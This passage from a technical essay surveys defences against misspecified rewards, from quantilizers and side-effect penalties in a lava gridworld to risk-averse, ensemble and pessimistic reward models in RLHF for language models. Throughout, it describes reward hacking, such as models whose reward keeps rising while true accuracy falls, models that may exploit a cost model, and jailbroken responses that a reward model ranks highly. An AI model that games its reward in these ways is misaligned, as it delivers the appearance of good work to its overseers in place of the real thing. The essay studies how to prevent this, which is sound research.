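Picking from the top share q can raise the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/q. Let P be the trusted distribution, Q the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) any cost that is never negative. Then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action a, and multiplying by c(a) and summing over the actions gives

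expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P.

This holds for every such cost, including any nobody has thought of. The limit 1/q resembles the 1/α in the dual form of CVaR, but 1/q restricts the agent's own choices, while 1/α restricts how far an imagined adversary can change the probabilities.

Suppose the engineer's own driving takes her over the lava on one run in a thousand, at a hidden cost of 100 points, and on all other runs she takes the detour. The crossing has the highest proxy return, so it is always in the top share:

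| q | Chance of crossing lava | Mean proxy return | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 6.006 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 6.06 | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 12 | 100 |

A quantilizer thus usually avoids an unfamiliar tile if the trusted distribution rarely enters it, and always avoids it if the distribution never does. Quantilization assumes that the trusted distribution does little expected harm, as measured by the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues object that a quantilizer will still sometimes choose harmful actions. As the table shows, it can also choose them more often than the trusted distribution does.

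*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to choosing an apple at random from a heap with one rotten apple, which is safe enough if the heap is large. It also raises two practical problems: it is unclear where the trusted distribution would come from, and q is hard to set because lowering it seems to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build other agents as quantilizers.

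*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one bad state that falsely shows a reward of 1. An agent that picks at random among states showing at least 0.9 has at least ten to choose from, so it picks the bad state at most 10% of the time. Its mean true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas an agent that chooses the highest visible reward might settle in the bad state. But the agent that picks at random first wanders until it has visited every state, also at random, so it would cross the lava at least once before choosing where to stay.

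### Penalising side effects

An agent can also receive a reward for leaving the world much as it found it. Krakovna and colleagues do this by imagining that the agent will have another, unknown task in the same place. At the end of an episode in state s, it receives an extra reward of

k × Σ F(i) × E[γ^N(i)], summing over possible future tasks i,

where F(i) is the probability of task i, N(i) is the number of steps it would take to complete the task from s, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and k is the weight given to future tasks. (The agent also gets smaller amounts along the way.) Breaking a vase loses the extra reward for any task that needs an intact vase.

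This reward could also make the agent interfere with other people. In one of the researchers' grids, a plate of sushi moves along a belt towards a diner. Once he eats it, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent's options with those it would have had after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The diner would have eaten the sushi under that baseline, so the agent no longer gains by removing it.

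On the grids where the researchers could calculate the future-task reward exactly, this method avoided all side effects and all interference. A simpler reward, for being able to return to the starting state, failed whenever the task required an irreversible action. When a neural network estimated the future-task reward, the agent caused 0.12 side effects per episode on the vase grid and 1.04 on the largest puzzle, compared with 1 and 3 without the extra reward.

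Whether this keeps the robot off lava depends on the damage. If a ruined casing rules out a fifth of the possible later tasks, crossing loses about 0.2 × k points, ignoring discounting, so the robot takes the detour if k is above 30. It would still cross a red tile whose harm leaves no lasting trace, but it does not avoid new ground that is harmless. Instead of relying on reward uncertainty, this approach assumes that harm takes the form of lost options, measured against a suitable baseline.

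Krakovna and colleagues also discuss risk-averse reinforcement learning, citing the CVaR planner that Chow and colleagues tested on a map with obstacles. They write that such methods help an agent avoid being trapped or damaged if that lowers its reward, but do not discourage it from breaking vases that the reward function ignores. This is close to the argument examined here.

### Screening new experience

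Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, have the agent check each new experience before learning from it. The method trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method relies on the agent starting with data free of reward hacking, so that its first estimates reflect the intended task.

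With this approach, agents in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the "absent supervisor" grid, for example, the early data always included the supervisor, so the agent learned that the yellow tile was bad. It then rejected later evidence that the tile sometimes carried no penalty.

The method would not protect our robot, though. To save time, it checks only experiences whose reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction. The robot loses 1 point for a lava square, just as it does for a dirt square, so it would accept the crossing without a check. Even if it did check, its estimates would favour the shorter route. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if those estimates are within ε of the true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε. The robot scores the lava crossing at 12 instead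 of −88, so ε is 100 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 200 points, which makes it useless here. The method is better suited to catching loopholes that give a surprising bonus than to catching missing penalties.

### Penalties as doubts about the reward

Some of these restraints are equivalent to reward uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that when an agent receives a bonus for randomness, or entropy, in its actions, its total score equals its expected return under the worst reward function in a certain set. An earlier version of the result appeared in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019). According to Liu and colleagues, Derman, Geist and Mannor showed in 2021 that problems with entropy or squared penalties on the policy are special cases of planning with uncertain rewards. Brekelmans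 and colleagues extended the analysis to a wide family of penalties, including KL divergence from a reference policy.

The sets contain only some errors. Take a single choice between routes, with a KL penalty of weight λ. Let p(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes route a, and let Δ(a) be the amount by which the true return of that route falls short of its proxy return. The true reward is in the set only if

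Σ p(a) × exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

Δ is 100 for the lava crossing and 0 for the detour, so the guarantee covers the missing penalty only if the reference policy never crosses the lava. In that case the sum is exactly 1, however large the penalty. If the reference policy ever crosses, the sum is above 1 and only a weaker guarantee holds. With p = 1% and λ = 1, it allows the true return to fall 95.4 points below the robot's score.

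An entropy bonus alone therefore does little for the robot, since it treats all routes as equally trustworthy. The robot crosses the lava on 99.8% of runs with a bonus of weight 1, and still on 65% with a weight of 10. No weight can bring this below half, because the lava has the higher proxy return. Randomness helps more when an error affects only a few of many routes. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The agent without the entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the agent with the bonus used many routes and often got round it.

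Eysenbach and Levine write that an entropy-seeking agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, whereas Brekelmans and colleagues find that it is. Their accounts differ because they measure randomness differently. Eysenbach and Levine use entropy, a bonus that can lift the score above the actual return, so the score isn't a lower limit on the return. Brekelmans and colleagues use KL divergence from a uniformly random policy, which ranks policies the same way but is a penalty, so the score never exceeds the return.

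Policy penalties thus protect against certain errors in the reward, while CVaR protects against errors in the probabilities of outcomes, such as when ice is more slippery than the robot expected. Eysenbach and Levine extend their guarantee to wrong transition probabilities, but only by training the agent on a different, pessimistic reward. This reward is the logarithm of the original reward, scaled by the length of the episode, plus a bonus for entering situations where the next state is hard to predict. The logarithm makes each extra point of reward worth less than the last, which is a familiar way to make an agent averse to outcome risk.

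### All rewards that correlate with the proxy

Liu and colleagues start from an explicit assumption about the error. They suppose that, across the states and actions of a reference policy, the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy. Their agent then plans for the worst reward function that meets this condition. If we rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the score is

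r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²),

where χ² measures the distance from the reference policy, as in ORPO. As long as the agent visits only what the reference policy visits, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least this score, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

The assumption does not constrain rewards in states that the reference policy never visits, so the worst reward function can make those states arbitrarily bad. In theory, this keeps the agent off an unfamiliar tile completely. But the correlation between the routes' proxy and true returns depends heavily on how often the reference policy crosses the red tile. Suppose that on the three-route grid the policy takes the paving on 70% of runs and the ice on nearly all the rest. If it never crosses the red tile, the correlation is 1, despite the 100-point error. The correlation falls to 0.49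 if the policy crosses the tile on one run in a thousand, and to 0.05 if it crosses on one in a hundred.

In practice, the agent has to estimate how often each policy visits each state, and it does this with a neural network. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's agents sometimes entered states unknown to the reference policy because this network had too little training. They trained it for longer and compared the two methods on five tasks. A score of 0 means doing as well as the reference policy:

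| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case method | Worst-case reward, ORPO | Worst-case reward, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method has a better worst case than ORPO on every task, sometimes by a huge margin, but it earns less true reward on three of the five. ORPO's designers chose its correlation setting using the true reward, which nobody could do in a real application, so the comparison of true rewards favours ORPO. Still, the true reward function was evidently far from the worst possible one, and planning for the worst reduced the true reward the new method earned.

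Better estimates also explain part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the longer network training, its worst case improved on all four tasks where they tried this, and on the tomato task it beat the new method. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network classified no states as unfamiliar. The researchers suspect that it may have missed unfamiliar states, in which case the agent would have had no protection there.

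A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features earned more true reward than the general method on both tasks where the researchers tried it, scoring 16.5 on traffic and 3.7 on the pandemic. But its worst-case performance fell when they scored it with features it had not seen in training. As with the RGB values, a narrow set of candidates makes the agent less cautious, which helps only if the set is right.

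### The claim that survives

One could defend the original claim by arguing that all these restraints are forms of reward uncertainty. Policy penalties do correspond to sets of reward functions, and so do quantilizers. Suppose an adversary can choose any hidden cost with a given average under the trusted distribution. It will put the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised the most relative to that distribution, so the agent should limit that increase.

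But these sets come from a trusted policy and a penalty weight, not from evidence about what the designer wants. If the engineer told the robot that she doesn't mind lava, a posterior over rewards would change, while a trusted policy that avoids lava would stay the same. Side-effect penalties are even less related to reward uncertainty, because they depend on what the agent can do after it acts.

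An agent that chooses policies only by applying a risk measure to its proxy return has no reason to avoid an unanticipated state that scores well. To give it one, the designer has to supply something beyond that return, such as a posterior that gives meaningful probability to the state's true value, a trusted policy that avoids the state, or a measure of the options that entering the state would destroy.

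## The same distinction in language model training

The engineer wrote her robot's reward function by hand. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to every question, so companies that build chatbots usually train a reward function on people's judgments. The learned function can be wrong too. Cautious developers can guard against answers that it scores badly, or against the possibility that its scores are mistaken.

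### From preferences to a proxy reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

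In one pair from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date, and the annotator prefers this answer. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the standard assumption is

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(first) − r(second)))).

A lead of 2 points thus means an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point.

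The reward model is a proxy reward. If annotators like confident mistakes, it will score confident mistakes highly, and for kinds of answers that nobody compared it has to extrapolate. Most developers therefore also subtract a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which acts as the trusted policy. The penalty is a KL divergence with a weight β. (This β is unrelated to the designer's reliability in inverse reward design.)

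*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the action. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so chance enters only through users' prompts and the model's random choice of tokens.

### Caution about the scores of one reward model

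Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to the scores of a single, fixed reward model. At each training step, the language model completes a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the completions. Early training uses the whole batch so that it includes some successes. Later steps gradually exclude more of the highest-scoring completions until only the lowest-scoring share α remains, many of which come from the hardest prompts.

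The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. It had to finish film reviews in a positive tone, or finish online comments without being toxic. On the worst prompts in a sample of 5,000, the average scores were as follows (higher is better):

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive sentiment | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
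| Jigsaw comments, lack of toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, lack of toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training did best on all three tasks, although the review scores varied a lot between the three training runs. A single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, produced a similar gain on reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11.

Automatic classifiers of sentiment and toxicity produced these scores, and the paper treats them as the reward. In one of its examples, the higher score goes to a review that contradicts itself. The review begins by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", and adds that it would watch the film over and over. The classifier gives this 0.69, against −1.50 for ordinary RLHF's more negative continuation.

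The paper also reports perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, as a check on coherence. But it computes perplexity on existing positive reviews, not on what the models wrote, so this check would not detect the contradiction.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so users can set its level of caution after training. For each prompt, the method applies CVaR across the model's possible responses. One task was to avoid harmful responses in 19 categories, with a learned cost model scoring the responses. The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters.

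On the worst 20% of responses, the original model averaged −2.83. Models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method averaged 5.57 when trained on the worst 90% of responses and 8.48 when trained on the worst 10%. The new model averaged 8.54 with α set to 20%, a value not used in its training.

The researchers then had Gemma 4, a general-purpose language model, rate the safety of the responses. At α = 20%, the original model won almost none of its comparisons with the new one, while a model trained specifically for that α won 56%. This check is useful because Gemma's ratings weren't used in training. But the study lists no model trained to maximise the mean score, so it can't show what CVaR added to ordinary RLHF. Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no people rated the responses and that their models may have exploited the cost model.

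Their objective also has a curious property. It applies CVaR to each response's score after subtracting the penalty, which gives

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y and π_ref(y) is the probability under the trusted policy. The policy with the highest mean has π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we substitute this into the formula, r(y) cancels and every response is worth β × ln Z. For example, suppose two responses score 4 and 2, the trusted policy finds them equally likely, and β = 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%, and both are worth 3.43 after the penalty.

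The best risk-neutral policy therefore has no spread in its penalised scores, so its CVaR equals its mean. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, since CVaR never exceeds the mean. The same policy is best at every α, much as in the deterministic gridworlds. In practice α can still affect the result, because training stops before the optimum and a small network can't treat every prompt separately. (It would also matter in theory if CVaR applied to the raw scores and the penalty were separate.)

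A better lower tail is a benefit if the reward model is right about what is bad, as toxicity classifiers often are. But it is no evidence that the reward model is right. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a medicine in two ways. A careful answer scores 8 on nine samples out of ten and 1 on the tenth, when the warnings are worded clumsily. A smooth answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, which the annotators didn't know about, and always scores 7. A risk-neutral model prefers the careful answer because its mean is higher, 7.3 against 7. A model that maximises CVaR at 10% switches to the smooth answer, which raises its worst scores from 1 to 7 and would do so equally if the omitted interaction were harmless.

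### Caution across reward models

Developers can represent uncertainty about the scores by training an ensemble of reward models, each from a different starting point or on different data. Each model scores the same response separately and serves as one candidate reward function.

The scores then have to become a single number for training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from a game against an adversary. Suppose reward model i gives the response a score of r_i and has a probability p_i of being right. The adversary can replace these probabilities with others, q_i, to lower the average score, but it pays β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The effective reward is

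min over q of [Σ q_i × r_i + β × Σ q_i × ln(q_i / p_i)].

To find the minimum, we set the derivative for each q_i to zero while keeping the sum of the q_i at 1. This gives

q_i = p_i × exp(−r_i/β) / Z, where now Z = Σ p_i × exp(−r_i/β).

The adversary therefore shifts probability towards the reward models with the lowest scores. In the second sum, ln(q_i / p_i) equals −r_i/β − ln Z, so the r_i terms cancel and leave

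effective reward = −β × ln Z = −β × ln E[exp(−r/β)].

This is Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion with γ = 1/β. They applied it to the returns of different runs under one reward function, whereas here it applies to the scores of one response under different reward functions.

The formula includes three simpler rules, which Hahami and colleagues trace to Coste and colleagues (2024). When β is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities keeps the adversary from moving them much, and the effective reward approaches the mean score. When β is close to zero, that penalty nearly disappears, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score. In between, the effective reward is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. The β in this game doesn't have to equal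 the weight of the penalty for leaving the trusted policy, although the paper sets them equal for simplicity.

Suppose five equally credible reward models score a suspect response at 8, 8, 8, 8 and −2, and all score an ordinary response at 5. The suspect response has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16:

| β | Effective reward of suspect response | Mean − variance/(2β) | Better response by effective reward |
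|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.92 | 5.92 | Suspect |
| 10 | 5.05 | 5.2 | Suspect |
| 5 | 3.88 | 4.4 | Ordinary |
| 1 | −0.39 | −2 | Ordinary |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −10 | Ordinary |

One outlying score is enough to reverse the choice when β is below about 9.6. In the last row, the variance penalty gives the response a score of −10, although no reward model scored it below −2. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the rest of the distribution well.

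The paper also derives a formula with the opposite sign, β × ln E[exp(r/β)], by treating reward as the logarithm of a probability of success and averaging over the uncertainty. At β = 5, this formula raises the suspect response's score from 6 to 7.05, so disagreement among the reward models makes the response more attractive. Using several reward models therefore makes training cautious only if developers choose the pessimistic formula.

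### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose all five reward models give a response 9 points because it cites a convincing source that doesn't exist. Its effective reward is 9 at every β, since the adversary can only reweight five identical scores.

According to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but that every member missed some of the same failures. Ensembles helped more when their members differed before being trained as reward models than when the differences arose only during that training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods, likewise found that a reward model's size and initialisation mattered most.

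Afrin and Shihab show how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten reward models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth less than 2.

Selecting the response with the highest score makes the error that remains after averaging reward models worse. Suppose a chatbot writes K responses and returns the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the average error and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2 × v × ln K) on average, ignoring any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. With 1,000 responses and individual errors that have a standard deviation of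 1 point, the limit is 3.7 points for one reward model, 1.2 for ten with independent errors, and 2.8 for ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation of why averaging helps. It proves that improvements under a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two rewards are close enough on average for the base model's responses. An ensemble's average can be closer to the true reward than a single member is, but only to the extent that the members' errors cancel.

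*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of judges from four model families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Each judged whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability of "Yes". The trained model's accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment didn't test pessimism, because it used the mean, but taking the lowest score would not have helped with any mistake that all four judges made.

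Developers also cannot find shared errors by studying the scores more carefully. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same. The response with the invented source might be worth 9, or it might be worth −10 with every judge scoring it 19 points too high.

Evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish these cases, but it has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that when developers use a stronger judge as the standard, the judge's random errors look exactly like errors shared by the ensemble. They recommend using two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate language model.

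### Pessimistic rewards in practice

Developers can also build the pessimism into a single reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly picks the response with the highest current score out of 64. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce how far these responses outscore those of a reference policy, while keeping its predictions of the annotators' choices accurate. Many reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, and PET looks for one that is unfavourable to the responses a search would find. Like Brown and colleagues' robot in the grid of red and white squares, PET measures performance relative to a reference.

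The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise online posts. Another language model compared the summaries with ones that people had written, and the trained models won these shares of the comparisons:

| Reward used in training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking and the pessimistic one did not. This is good evidence that pessimism about the reward can replace the penalty, though its advantage over standard practice was small (40.8% against 40.2%).

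On a second task, writing positive continuations of film reviews, the pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF with the penalty and 95.0 for the best competing method. The same model produced the preference labels and scored the results, so the score counts as the true reward here. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for PET that assumes the reward model can represent the true reward. The robot that saw lava only as RGB values would not meet that condition.

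Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared defences against reward hacking on Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. One defence, WARM, averages the parameters of several reward models to make a single one. The method they propose, PAR, subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the model's response, then applies an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. A language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length. The model trained on the unmodified reward won 0.1% of these comparisons, the one trained with WARM 60.7% and the one trained with PAR 70.8%.

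PAR complicates a simple version of the argument against outcome risk aversion. Above the reference score, each extra point of proxy reward is worth less, as it would be for a risk-averse agent, and this worked better than combining several reward models. But the S-shaped function doesn't change which response has the highest score. It reduces how much the language model gains by raising an already high score, so the penalty for leaving the trusted policy has more influence. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, which involves no risk aversion, had a 67.0% win rate. Most of the gain therefore probably came from limiting how strongly training optimized the reward.

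### When annotators disagree

Members of an ensemble disagree because several reward functions fit the comparisons. Annotators also disagree with each other, and collecting more comparisons won't change that. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority depend on it.

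Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. The mention adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so a standard reward model scores that answer ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher. The comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. With enough data, every member of an ensemble would give this same difference, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

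Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When something that affects people's choices is missing from the data, standard training ranks answers by their average probability of beating another answer. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and it can rank answers differently than average utility does.

For the reward model, such disagreement is chance, because the next annotator may be rich or poor and more labels from the same population won't change the split. Singha calls it aleatoric for this reason, but also treats it as a sign that the objective is ambiguous. For the company, the disagreement can be reward uncertainty. Until somebody decides whose preferences should count, the chatbot has several candidate reward functions, and more labels won't determine which one to use.

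Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data that mixed two kinds of comparison. Some annotators were told to prefer helpful and honest responses, and others to prefer responses that didn't comply with harmful requests. The reward model's input didn't include these instructions. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, work by putting these two aims in conflict.

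Suppose a jailbroken response scores 8 for helpfulness and −6 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 2. If each aim accounts for half the data, the jailbroken response has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.5, but the refusal scores higher in the worst 10% of the distribution, −1 against −6. In the experiments, risk aversion over the learned distribution greatly reduced how often the reward model ranked jailbroken responses higher.

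The calculation resembles risk-averse fine-tuning but uses a different distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst scores that one reward model gives to different responses, whereas here the response stays fixed and the standard for judging it varies. A lower quantile of the scores across standards can guard against an error in the reward, provided that the low scores come from people or aims that the average wrongly gives too little weight.

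There must also be enough dissenters to change the choice, just as the bad candidate needed enough probability on the three-route grid. A smaller α would give a small group more influence, but would also let a tiny group veto almost anything by scoring it very low.

The low scores must also reflect annotators' actual opinions. Annotators who misread a question create a lower tail of scores too, and a risk-averse model would then avoid answers that are merely hard to judge. Asking the same annotators again would help separate these mistakes from lasting differences of opinion.

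Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, measured a similar problem while training models on medical questions. They scored each answer on 5 to 17 criteria and combined the scores with the same log-exponential formula, so that a good score on one criterion couldn't fully make up for a failure on another. For their largest model, this raised the best result on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 0.207 with plain averaging to 0.254. But when they replaced the verdicts on one criterion with random noise, the formula gave that criterion 1.2 times an equal share of the weight, and taking the lowest score gave it 2.1 times an equal share.

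Even with accurate labels, the choice can depend on where zero is set on each annotator's scale, as it did for worst-case planners. If we set the answer without the Pell Grant to zero for everyone, the answer that mentions it is worth −1 to most users, so judging by the worst 10% leads to leaving it out. If we instead set the answer that mentions it to zero, leaving it out is worth −20 to the poorer users, so judging by the worst 10% leads to mentioning it. Both versions fit the same comparisons, so the developers need another reason to set one answer to zero, such as a judgment that every student should have enough information to find a way to pay for college.

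If every annotator finds the same false answer convincing, its scores will be high with little spread, so the lower quantile will also be high. Singha rules this out by assuming the error in a reward is never larger than some function of the measured uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab's result means nobody can check this assumption from the annotators' scores alone.
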